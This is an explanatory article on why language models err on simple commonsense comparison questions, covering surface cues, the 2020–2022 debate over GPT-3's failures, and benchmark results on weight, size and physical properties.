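# Commonsense errors by language models on simple comparison questions

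## What a simple comparison question asks of a language model

A comparison question asks which of two options has more of some property or is the better choice. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give wrong answers to comparison questions that a child would get right. Answering them takes commonsense knowledge, meaning everyday facts that nearly every adult knows but rarely states, such as that ships are heavier than stones people can lift. The errors are odd because a model that makes one can often state the fact it needed to answer correctly.

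### The rock and the ferry

Which is heavier, a rock or a ferry? Washington State Ferries' *Fleet Guide* (2020) gives the Spokane, one of its larger car ferries, a displacement of 4,860 long tons, or about 4,940 tonnes. A floating ship's displacement equals its weight. A round rock 20 cm across, with a typical density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, weighs about 11 kg. The ferry is more than 400,000 times heavier.

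On the ordinary reading the question has one answer, even though it doesn't give the rock's size. The diameter of a sphere of mass m and density ρ is the cube root of 6m/(πρ), so a 5,000-tonne rock would be about 15 metres across, the height of a five-storey building. Matching even the lightest ferries in the Washington fleet, at 1,515 long tons, would take a boulder 10 metres across. Such boulders exist, but nobody who says just "a rock" means one of them.

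The rock and the ferry are only an illustration, but researchers have long used similar pairs. For instance, *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons* (Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) looks at size and weight with questions such as whether a house is bigger than a person.

To answer, a person or a program has to work out which property the question is about, recall or estimate its value for each object, compare the two values, and name the right object. The estimates can be very rough here. Someone who doesn't know the ferry's displacement can reason that the Spokane carries 188 cars and that a single car weighs a hundred times as much as the rock. An estimate of the ferry's weight could be a thousand times too low and still give the right answer, so imprecise knowledge is a poor explanation for an error on this question.

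Mistaking another measure for weight is more likely to produce a wrong answer when the two objects are close in weight. Ships also have a gross tonnage, which sounds like a weight but is a function of the volume of the ship's enclosed spaces under the *International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships*, a treaty of the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The Alaska Marine Highway System's *Matanuska Vessel Information Table* lists the ferry Matanuska's displacement as 5,569 long tons, and its gross tonnage as 9,214 by the international rules and 3,029 by the domestic ones. Anyone who took 3,029 for its weight would wrongly conclude that the Spokane is the heavier ship, though the same mistake wouldn't change the answer in a comparison with the 11 kg rock.

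A language model can also answer a comparison question without comparing the two things. People often call rocks heavy but rarely mention the weight of ferries, so a model that relied on word associations would say that a rock is heavier than a ferry. Such an association is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that can predict an answer without the relevant fact. Other surface cues include the order of the options and how well known the things are. Because surface cues often point to the right answer, a system trained on text can learn to use them, and a wrong answer may be the only sign that it has.

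### From text to an answer

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes how a model gets from a question to a reply. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The software converts each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of processing layers mixes these lists so that each token's numbers depend on the tokens around it. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model over billions or trillions of tokens of text so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings.

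The software writes a reply by picking a next token, adding it to the text and running the model again. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

This procedure has no separate step for looking up two weights and comparing them. Any comparison happens inside the layers, as the model computes probabilities for the next token. Training favours whatever helps predict text, which can include both how much ships weigh and the fact that people often call rocks heavy.

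Because a language model outputs probabilities, researchers can measure which of two sentences it rates as more probable without having it generate an answer. They multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens in each sentence and compare the results. In the research that Chang and Bergen survey, models gave correct physical comparisons such as "A bear is bigger than a cat" higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and larger models did this better.

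A common way to express such a preference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers:

log-odds = ln( P(ferry) / P(rock) )

If the model gives both answers the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are zero. At 90% for the ferry and 10% for the rock, the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2, and with the percentages swapped they are about −2.2. This scale is useful for measuring cues because one can treat a cue as adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose a model starts at 2.2 and a change of wording shifts the log-odds 1 unit towards the rock. The result is 1.2, which still means about 77% for the ferry. A shift of 3 units would give −0.8, making the rock the more probable answer. An experimenter who only counted right and wrong answers would not detect the 1-unit shift, because the more probable answer would stay the same.

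Log-odds also show when a model barely prefers the right answer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reproduces a test in which the text states that John is the father of Paul and Paul is the father of Ben, with two other families mixed in, and the model has to name John's grandchild. The model gave Ben a probability of 0.33 and the grandchildren in the other two families 0.32 and 0.31. The log-odds of Ben over the runner-up are only about 0.03, so the model was guessing even though it ranked the right answer first.

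A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Since it predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has written itself, this reasoning can change the answer. Once it has written "a ferry weighs thousands of tonnes, a rock a few kilograms", it is much more likely to answer "ferry". It can then work through the steps of the comparison in the text instead of only inside its layers. Chang and Bergen report that for models with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to produce valid reasoning. Developers have since trained many models to reason this way without the instruction. A chain of thought helps only if the model writes down the relevant fact, and orderly reasoning about how hard and dense rocks are leads to the wrong answer.

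### Three causes of a wrong answer

Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a case in which a model's responses "significantly diverge from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". They include both cases where the model plainly does badly at a task and cases where it seems to do well but its performance is unstable, so that it makes errors after a small change to the question that should make no difference. The definition is broad and doesn't specify why the output went wrong. For a comparison question, there are at least three possible reasons.

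The model may lack usable knowledge of a fact it needs, such as what a ferry weighs, or have the fact wrong. Song and colleagues list gaps in knowledge of size, weight and softness among the known failures. In their example, a small model called Dolly replied that flannel is more rigid than a baseball. They trace such gaps to training on text alone, without the experience of handling things. That explanation may hold for flannel, but it is less convincing for ferries, because people don't learn a ferry's weight by handling it either, and operators publish the figures.

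A model may also have the fact but not use it. One of the survey's examples comes from school trigonometry. A model correctly worked out the tangent of one of the smaller angles in a right triangle and correctly said that the tangent of 90° does not exist. Asked for the tangent of the right angle in the same triangle, it answered 24/7. It had both pieces of knowledge but failed to combine them. Chang and Bergen describe the same weakness with the comparison question "Who lived longer, George Washington or Julius Caesar?". As models grew, they got better at recalling single facts, but their ability to combine facts with reasoning barely improved. The finding covers models from 2022 and earlier, so it doesn't show how often current models fail, but it does establish that a model can recall facts and still fail to use them.

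The remaining possibility is that the model misreads the question. "Heavier" is easy to misread because people use it loosely to mean "denser". SERC's *Density and Specific Gravity* (2011), a set of geology exercises, warns students about this using two rocks. A 60 g rock with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre is heavier but less dense than a 45 g rock with a density of 3. The ferry floats, so its average density is lower than water's, while granite is 2.8 times as dense as water. A model that took "heavier" to mean "denser" would answer "rock", which is the right answer to the question as the model read it.

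All three causes can produce the same one-word reply, so the reply alone is not enough to tell them apart. Follow-up questions help. If the model answers that a ferry weighs fifty kilograms, it lacks the fact. If it gives reasonable weights for both and still picks the rock, it had the fact but didn't use it. If it explains that rock is the denser material, it misread the question. Even then, some cases remain unclear. Song and colleagues cite a test in which models were told that a light bulb is in a house and correctly denied that the bulb is bigger than the house. When told instead that a house is in a light bulb, they gave the same answer, although a bulb with a house inside it would have to be bigger. They may have misread the unusual sentence as the usual one, or read it correctly and still relied on the normal sizes of bulbs and houses.

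On the latter account, the error is a relevance failure, in which the model answers from a fact or cue that does not settle the question and ignores the one that does. The fact it uses may be true, such as that houses are bigger than light bulbs or that ferries float.

### Relevance and the frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers have long asked how a reasoner finds the facts that matter. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would reach its goal. Such a program needs a description of what each action changes. Driving a car to the next town changes the car's location, but not its colour, its owner or the height of the town hall. A logical system can infer that these stay the same only if its rules allow it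 to, and a list of everything an action leaves unchanged would be endless. The frame problem, in its technical sense, is how to represent the effects of actions without listing all the obvious things they leave unchanged.

That problem is largely solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. McCarthy (1985) thought so too, and credited non-monotonic reasoning, in which a conclusion stands by default but is withdrawn when new information contradicts it. For example, the car keeps its colour unless somebody paints it. But philosophers had by then used the same name for a wider question, which is how people seem able to decide based on what is relevant to a situation without first going through everything that is irrelevant. McCarthy wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem and find another for the wider one, but it stuck to both.

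Language models avoid the narrow version of the frame problem because nobody writes rules of action for them, but they still face the wider problem of picking out the relevant facts. A model's training text includes countless facts about rocks and ferries, such as what granite is made of and when the last ferry leaves, but almost none of them help determine which is heavier. In this question, at least, the word "heavier" identifies the relevant property.

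### When the options are actions

Questions about what to do are also comparisons, but they seldom name the quantity to compare. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive somewhere is asking which option better serves the purpose of the trip. The answer often depends on quantities such as distance, time or the price of parking, and the model can compare those much as it would compare the weights of a rock and a ferry. But it first has to work out which quantities matter.

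Sometimes none of the properties being compared matter, because a hidden constraint, an unstated condition, decides the answer. If the errand is to a car wash, the car has to be there. An option either meets this condition or doesn't, so the condition can't be weighed against other properties. Walking may be cheaper, healthier and, over a short distance, just as quick, but these advantages don't help if the walker arrives without the car. A model that carefully compares walking and driving on those points has done the later steps of a comparison well, but on properties that don't decide the answer.

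A question about the past can hide a constraint in the same way. One example in Chang and Bergen is "Did Julius Caesar ever visit George Washington?". The question contains no dates, but the answer depends on them, since a visit requires both people to be alive at the same time. Models in the work they survey struggled to apply known facts to questions like this one. The words "visit", "Caesar" and "Washington" are associated with journeys, generals and heads of state, and the model itself has to supply the fact that Caesar had been dead for about 1,800 years by Washington's time.

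## The first published failures and the argument over them, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The model continued the text a user typed, called the prompt, and was not yet a chatbot. People with early access soon published questions that it got wrong, and an argument began over what such examples show.

### The toaster and the pencil

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 five pairs of things and asked which in each pair is heavier. He started from OpenAI's standard prompt for asking the model questions, which consists of five factual questions with their answers. When he asked "Which is heavier, a toaster or a pencil?", GPT-3 replied that a pencil is heavier. It got the other four pairs right: a mouse and an elephant, a mouse and a toaster, a paper clip and a can of soda, and a football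 player and a car.

Lacker suspected a gap in knowledge, since there is probably no web page that compares the weights of toasters and pencils. But there is probably no page that compares mice and toasters either, and GPT-3 got that pair right. An explanation based on the order of the options fits all five answers better. GPT-3 named the second option every time, which was wrong only for the toaster and pencil question, the only one that put the heavier object first. Five questions are too few to establish that GPT-3 was simply picking the second option, though asking them again with the options reversed would have been an easy check. Later experiments tested the effect of order properly.

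Lacker warned that different prompts could change the model's behaviour drastically. His prompt contained no nonsensical questions, and GPT-3 generated the answer that his foot has two eyes. Other users found prompts that enabled it to handle such questions.

### Marcus and Davis's 157 runs

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis put together a much larger collection in August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Most were little stories for GPT-3 to continue. Their article, MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, presents six failures:

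- Someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
- A dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had the host saw off the top half of the door.
- A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit.
- The narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."
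- Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he has one. GPT-3 had Penny add that he will get a top.
- A guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 drifted into the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

The bathing suit story illustrates a relevance failure. It includes facts in favour of wearing the bathing suit but omits the deciding one, that courts don't accept swimwear. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 predicted a death in the grape juice story because sentences about being thirsty, being unable to smell a drink and drinking it often come before a death, not because it inferred anything about grape juice. They concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

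In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 runs, which cover about 80 distinct prompts. They tried most prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and a setting of 0 removes the randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which were nearly right or just barely possible.

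The pair call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they deliberately wrote difficult prompts and then filtered them. They first tried each prompt on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones it continued sensibly without keeping a record of them. The 45% failure rate therefore does not measure how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

The successes are hard to interpret too. One prompt describes a photograph of several artists together, among them Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, born in 1928. At temperature 0, GPT-3 correctly continued that the photograph was a fake, but Marcus and Davis warned against concluding that it had compared the two dates. Another prompt starts with 60 potential jurors, of whom 38 leave. GPT-3 gave the size of the resulting jury as 12, which is usual for a jury but the wrong answer to the subtraction.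 The prompt ended with a stray space, and without it GPT-3 gave the right answer, 22.

### Better answers from other wordings

Marcus and Davis expected the reply that GPT-3 could solve these problems if someone worded them differently, and they gave an example. When they turned the juice story into a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, GPT-3 chose "safe". They objected that a user can't tell in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to rely on the model, but it doesn't show whether the model had the fact that the mixture is safe. One correct answer doesn't show this either, since a random choice between two options would be right half the time.

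A user of the forum LessWrong tried GPT-3 on several examples that Marcus had earlier used against its smaller predecessor, GPT-2. The prompt was an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and it described him as answering clearly and correctly. The user reported that GPT-3 handled all of the examples well. It did say that two plates with one cookie each hold two cookies and that an anvil will crush a foot, but when asked about three plates with one cookie each, it had Hawking answer eight. GPT-3 then wrote the interviewer's next line, which corrected the answer to three.

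Another question seemed hard to answer from memorized text. *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* (Crowley and rosiecam, 2022) asked what food you would use to prop a book open, and why. GPT-3 often answered with a banana, which is a good choice because it is fairly heavy and doesn't cover much of the page. But GPT-3 could almost never explain the choice, and readers pointed out that "banana" is a likely guess for any question about food. One reader, jared, changed the ending to "and why would that work?", and GPT-3 then suggested a can of food, whose weight would keep the pages open. Someone later tried the original question on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It warned that food could damage the book, then proposed a butternut squash or a large sweet potato with a fairly flat surface.

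### Alexander's six prompts and the full rerun

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that such errors disappear as models grow (Alexander 2022, *My Bet*). He was explaining his bet with a reader, Vitor, about image generators, which confused the details of what users asked for. Alexander expected larger ones to stop doing so, and he cited language models as the precedent. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, a newer version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded.

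He then ran the six failures from the magazine article and counted four right answers. He gave half credit for the question about the lawyer, because the model now wrote that a bathing suit is normally inappropriate in court but that the judge might be lenient. He gave no credit for the question about the present, in which the model now had Penny say of Jack, "He will like a bottom."

Alexander also thought some of the supposed errors were reasonable predictions of text. Both models had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English, but as Alexander pointed out, Americans don't tell each other they are fluent in English. When he wrote "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the model continued with "English".

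Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning the whole collection, this time 80 prompts at a single temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, which raised the success rate from 45% to 50%. Chance alone could produce a rise of that size, because the standard error of a 50% rate over 80 prompts is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or 5.6 percentage points. However, they found that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better.

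Some answers had got worse. In one prompt, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly gave the total as seven in 2020, but gave it as five in 2022. Alexander could not have noticed a change like this because he had tested only prompts that the older version failed.

The results for his six prompts look less impressive next to the other runs:

| Prompt | Marcus and Davis, 2020, temperature 0 | Marcus and Davis, 2020, temperature 0.7 | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
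|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | Failure | Failure | Right | Flawed |
| Dining table | Failure | Success | Right | Success |
| Bathing suit | Failure | Failure | Half credit | Failure |
| Jack's top | Failure | Failure | Wrong | Failure |
| Dry cleaner | Failure | Not run | Right | Success |
| Cigarette | Success | Failure | Right | Success |

For Jack's top, the last column comes from a slightly different wording. Alexander counted the dining table and the cigarette as fixed, but the 2020 model had already continued both sensibly at the other temperature setting. The two 2022 runs had different results on the grape juice, because in the later one GPT-3 wrote that the drink wouldn't taste great. So the dry cleaner is the only one of the six with no success in 2020 and a clear success in both 2022 tests, and Marcus and Davis had run it only once in 2020.

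### What a single transcript can show

A transcript of a wrong answer shows that a model gave that answer once. To judge how often it does so, readers need to know how the author chose the example. Davis (2022) is unusually frank about this in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He calls his results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and mentions that he left out about ten correct runs on one story.

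In one of these experiments, Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 answered that a new cow would have to be born, which takes nine months. But when he asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, it answered no. The word "when" presupposes that the cow will come back to life, and GPT-3's first answer was based on that premise. The nine-month answer is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 had not learned that death is permanent.

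Another version says the dead cow usually produced 7 gallons of milk a day and asks how much she will produce in the next week. GPT-3 answered that she would "logically" produce none, because she was dead, and "mathematically" produce 49 gallons. Her death settles the question, but GPT-3 still treated the multiplication as another way to solve it. A stated number similarly influenced answers to the car wash question that spread online in 2026.

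Randomness is another reason for caution. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, someone who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing a right answer and may report that the problem is fixed, even though the model hasn't changed. The chance of five right answers in a row is about 17% (0.7⁵). The newer GPT-3 seems to have varied less than this example might suggest, at least on the bathing suit prompt, where Alexander's output and Davis and Marcus's began with almost the same words.

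A published failure can also become training data, and a later model might then get that question right without getting any better at others like it. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders couldn't rule this out. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of his prompts and found no sign that the company had added the answers by hand. The full rerun also suggests that publication had little effect. All 157 runs, with comments on what GPT-3 had got wrong, had been online for almost two years, yet the newer version did only slightly better on them.

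Publishing every run prevents selective reporting of results, although the tester still chooses the questions. Davis (2022) published every run of a small test, posted on 19 June, after a LessWrong user claimed that GPT-3 could recognize nonsense if the prompt told it to reply "yo be real". Davis also gave it the option of saying "I don't know". GPT-3 dismissed some unusual but meaningful questions as nonsense, such as whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered seven questions outright and got five right. One right answer was that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but GPT-3 gave the same answer for 7 April, so the right answer was not evidence that it knew the date.

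Researchers were already running more careful tests by then. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), for instance, controlled for surface cues in its questions.

### New failures or fewer failures

Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed with Alexander that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought the underlying problem was that the models have no "cognitive models of the world", and he saw no reason to think that had changed. He cared whether the same general kinds of failure kept turning up, whatever happened to the particular examples. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

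Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. The two men's observations are compatible. If a model fails on a fraction f of the questions a tester tries, the tester needs 1/f attempts on average to find a failure, which is 2.5 attempts at a 40% failure rate and 100 at 1%. A determined tester could make either number of attempts in a day, so a steady supply of new failures doesn't show that the rate has stopped falling. Marcus accepted that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that breaking it might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one.

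Marcus and Alexander disagreed about where the trend would lead. Alexander (2022) argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that GPT-3, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, reasoned noticeably better, and that Marcus could name no kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve. He therefore saw no reason for progress to stop short of human level. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

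He also doubted that silly mistakes reveal a missing faculty. A five-year-old he tested on the same questions scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody would say she lacked some part of the brain that adults have. His point about what errors can prove is reasonable, but the scores mean little, because he tested only one child and Marcus and Davis had selected their questions for being hard for GPT-3, not for children.

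In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus (2022) objected that he had never claimed to have proof. He argued that developers had tried scaling very thoroughly, and that the remaining failures were evidence that they should look at alternatives. He put the chance that human-level AI would need some explicit manipulation of symbols at 80%, and read Alexander as putting it at 34%. He accepted two of the bets Alexander had proposed on the matter.

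If Marcus was right about the cause, fixing individual examples should do little for new questions of the same kind. If Alexander was right, larger models should do better on those questions too. To distinguish the two views well, researchers would need to write new questions for each new model, without first checking which ones it gets wrong, and count all the answers. Rerunning old prompts can't distinguish them very well.

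## What models learn about weight and size from text

Kevin Lacker was probably right that no web page compares the weights of a toaster and a pencil, and the same goes for most pairs of everyday objects. People write mainly to tell others things they don't know, so they leave out what is obvious, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) gives the example "people are smaller than houses", which hardly anyone writes down.

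Reporting bias also makes text a poor guide to how common things are. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, point out that unlikely events may be over-represented in text because they are worth mentioning. A writer has more reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, cite this bias as the reason why earlier language models did poorly on facts that people learn by looking, such as the colour of bananas and the shape of wheels. But they also cite evidence that models can learn a good deal about such things from text alone.

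### Recovering facts that nobody states

Sentences about what people do with objects often imply how big or heavy the objects are. If someone finds a key in a box, the key is smaller than the box. Kondo and colleagues went through a dictionary's list of 5,000 common words and found 139 verb phrases that indicate which of two objects is bigger, such as "contains", "fills" and "is covered by".

Text contains similar indirect evidence about weight, such as statements that children throw rocks, cars carry children, and crews load cars onto ferries. None of these statements compares a rock with a ferry, but together they imply that the ferry is heavier.

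A single sentence of this kind can mislead, since people push cars and ants carry leaves that weigh more than they do. Many sentences together are more reliable. Suppose a certain kind of sentence is three times as common when the first object it mentions is the heavier one. Each such sentence then triples the odds that the first object is heavier, as long as the sentences are independent, so five of them turn even odds into 243 to 1. A model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training rewards it for picking up the same regularities, because they help predict the next word.

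By 2020, models could do simple size comparisons. Kondo and colleagues cite a test from that year by Talmor and colleagues, which gave no context beyond the two objects. Of the models they compare on it, the best was RoBERTa-large, which has only 355 million parameters.

### Two tests of weight

Models did much worse on tests of weight. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) fills 14 question templates about ten physical concepts with everyday objects to make 18,736 multiple-choice questions. The weight questions use a leaf, a coin, an egg, an apple, a brick and a microwave, and nine people all agreed on that order from lightest to heaviest. In one template, four of the objects hit hockey pucks at the same speed, and the model has to choose the object whose puck slides the longest or shortest distance. In the other, two objects sit on a seesaw, and the model has to choose the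 one whose side moves up or down. Seventeen models, including versions of GPT-2, BERT and T5, averaged 36.5% on weight, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

Even this modest score may not reflect any knowledge of weight. The seesaw questions mention only two objects but offer four as answers, so a model that picked one of the two at random would get 50% on them. With 25% on the hockey questions, it would get 37.5% overall, slightly more than the models' average.

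Other results also suggest that the models were responding to the wording. Across all the questions about objects, they were right 40% of the time when the correct object came last in the description and 9% when it came third. On the weight questions, the largest GPT-2's accuracy changed by 43.5 percentage points when the question asked for the opposite extreme.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took their results as evidence that models need experience of the physical world, and predicted that much more text would bring only marginal gains. But the hockey questions also require knowing that a heavier object pushes a puck farther, so a model that knows a brick weighs more than an egg could still answer them incorrectly.

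Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested weight more directly in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* They took the weights of common objects from an existing dataset, ranging from a red Lego brick at 0.026 lb (12 g) to a drill at 2.664 lb (1.2 kg). They built 654 triplets such as "hair dryer, heavier than, red Lego brick", using only pairs that differ by more than 1 lb so that a person could feel the difference.

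To test a model such as OPT, they turned each triplet into two sentences, one with "heavier" and one with "lighter", and compared their perplexity:

PPL(s) = P(s)^(−1/n)

The model's answer is taken to be the sentence with the lower perplexity, P(s)^(-1/n), where P(s) is the probability the model gives the sentence and n is its number of tokens. OPT-175B, an open model about as large as GPT-3, was right 50.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

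That score is suspiciously close to 50%. Random guesses on 654 triplets would typically score about 2 percentage points above or below 50%, but all four sizes of OPT scored between 50.0% and 50.2%, with hardly any variation between wordings. A model that almost always preferred the same adjective would get this result if "heavier" were correct for half the triplets. For example, it might rate "heavier" as more probable whether a toaster was compared with a spoon or a spoon with a toaster. If OPT did this, the test mostly measured its preferred adjective and could have missed whatever it had learned about weight.

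BERT-large scored 50.0% without examples and 65.5% after further training on 16 example pairs. Sixteen pairs can't teach a model the weights of many objects, so probably it already had some of this knowledge and the examples helped it answer in the right form.

Models that had also learned from images did better, with 73% for the larger version of CLIP and 84% for BLIP. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn things about weight from images that they don't learn from text. However, they tested CLIP differently, by checking whether its representation of "a photo of a toaster" or of "a photo of a wooden spoon" was closer to that of a phrase such as "a photo of a heavy object". This applies the same adjective to both objects, so a general bias towards one adjective can't decide the answer. They also reported CLIP's results for whichever adjective worked best. When they trained small models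 from scratch on the same image captions, CLIP still scored higher, with 67% against 50% for a GPT-style model, but they still tested the two models differently.

The form of the question also seems to affect accuracy on size comparisons. RoBERTa-large scored 50.5% when Li and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about whether one object was larger than another. It scored 64% when Kondo and colleagues had it fill in the missing word in "The size of X is probably much ___ than the size of Y". The two studies also used different objects, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

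### Rating a property and choosing an object

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, built NEWTON, a test of over 700 household objects and eight properties: elasticity, stiffness, softness, sharpness, brittleness, malleability, surface smoothness and surface hardness. It leaves out weight and size but is useful here because it tests these eight properties in three ways. The model first rates a single object on a three-point scale, then judges or compares objects on a named property, and finally chooses an object for a purpose without being told which property matters.

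GPT-4 did worst on the simplest task, the ratings, where it scored 49.7%. It scored 78.7% when it had to choose the most or least sharp, soft or brittle of four objects, and 87.7% on the practical choices. In the rating score, each match with the majority of human annotators counts in proportion to how many of them agreed, so even a model that always gave the majority's answer would get 84.4%.

The results for stiffness are especially odd. GPT-4 scored 8.0% when it rated how much weight an object could bear on a three-option scale, far below chance. But it scored 95.7% when asked which of four objects to put at the bottom of a backpack, a question that depends on stiffness and brittleness. A model that knew nothing about stiffness should score near chance on the ratings, so GPT-4 more likely understood the scale differently from the annotators, for whom "high" meant that an object could easily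 bear more than 10 kg.

The backpack questions were also easier in one respect, because Wang and colleagues used objects from opposite ends of the scale. The two scores therefore don't measure the same knowledge equally well. Still, anyone who saw only the ratings would have badly underestimated what GPT-4 could do with these properties.

### When the situation reverses the usual sizes

A model can answer a question about ordinary objects correctly by using a stored association, such as one between houses and large size, without reasoning about the situation. To tell the two apart, Kondo and colleagues wrote contexts that reverse the usual order of size, such as one with a house inside a light bulb.

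The researchers turned their 139 verb phrases into sentence templates and filled them with nouns from a list of 195, which gave 1,112 sentences. "A key box contains a key" fits the usual sizes, whereas "A key box contains a monitor" implies an enormous key box or a tiny monitor. After each sentence, they asked which object was bigger in that situation. They also asked about the objects without context, and had crowdworkers answer the same questions.

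| Model | No context | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 49.4% | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 63.9% | 69.2% | 41.3% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 70.1% | 72.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-3 | 76.4% | 85.6% | 41.5% |
| People | 79.1% | 81.4% | 79.8% |

Without context, GPT-3 did almost as well as people, who scored only 79%. The human score suggests that some pairs had no clear order or that some crowdworkers answered carelessly. With a reversed context, GPT-3 fell to 41.5%, while people's accuracy did not change. BERT-large beat GPT-3 on the reversed contexts only because it was guessing throughout, with no learned information about usual sizes to bias its answers.

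GPT-3 made some use of the context. If it had ignored it, its 76% accuracy without context would have become about 24% on the reversed sentences, where the usual order is always wrong. Most of the help came from the prepositions "in" and "into". GPT-3 got 56.7% of the reversed questions right when the sentence contained one of them and 29.6% when it had to rely on the verb alone. People scored 82.9% and 76.9% in the same two cases.

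These errors come from applying knowledge of ordinary sizes where it isn't relevant. GPT-3 was generally right about ordinary sizes, but it relied on them even when the sentence it was given implied a different answer. More knowledge of ordinary sizes wouldn't help with such questions and could make the errors more frequent. For instance, ALBERT-XXL was more accurate than RoBERTa-large on ordinary sizes but scored lower on the reversed contexts.

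### Matching a sentence to its situation

Ivanova and colleagues extended this kind of test to 11 areas of knowledge. Each item in their test, EWoK, has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, the contexts are "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left" and the same text with "right". The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". If C₁ and C₂ are the contexts and T₁ and T₂ the targets that match them, the model gets full marks when

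P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each item tests two inequalities, each comparing the probability of the same target sentence in two contexts. A model gets a full point if both hold and half a point if only one does, so guessing gives 50%. A model gains nothing by preferring the word "left", which avoids the problem with "heavier" and "lighter" in the weight triplets.

They tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%, and people scored 95% when they rated how much sense each combination made. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, got 77.5%. Results varied a lot between areas:

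| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Social properties | 83.9% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| Material dynamics | 81.6% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Social relations | 76.1% | 85.6% | 99.2% |
| Quantities | 72.5% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
| Physical dynamics | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Properties of agents | 68.3% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Physical interactions | 67.2% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
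| Material properties | 66.9% | 75.5% | 92.1% |
| Physical relations | 62.7% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Spatial relations | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

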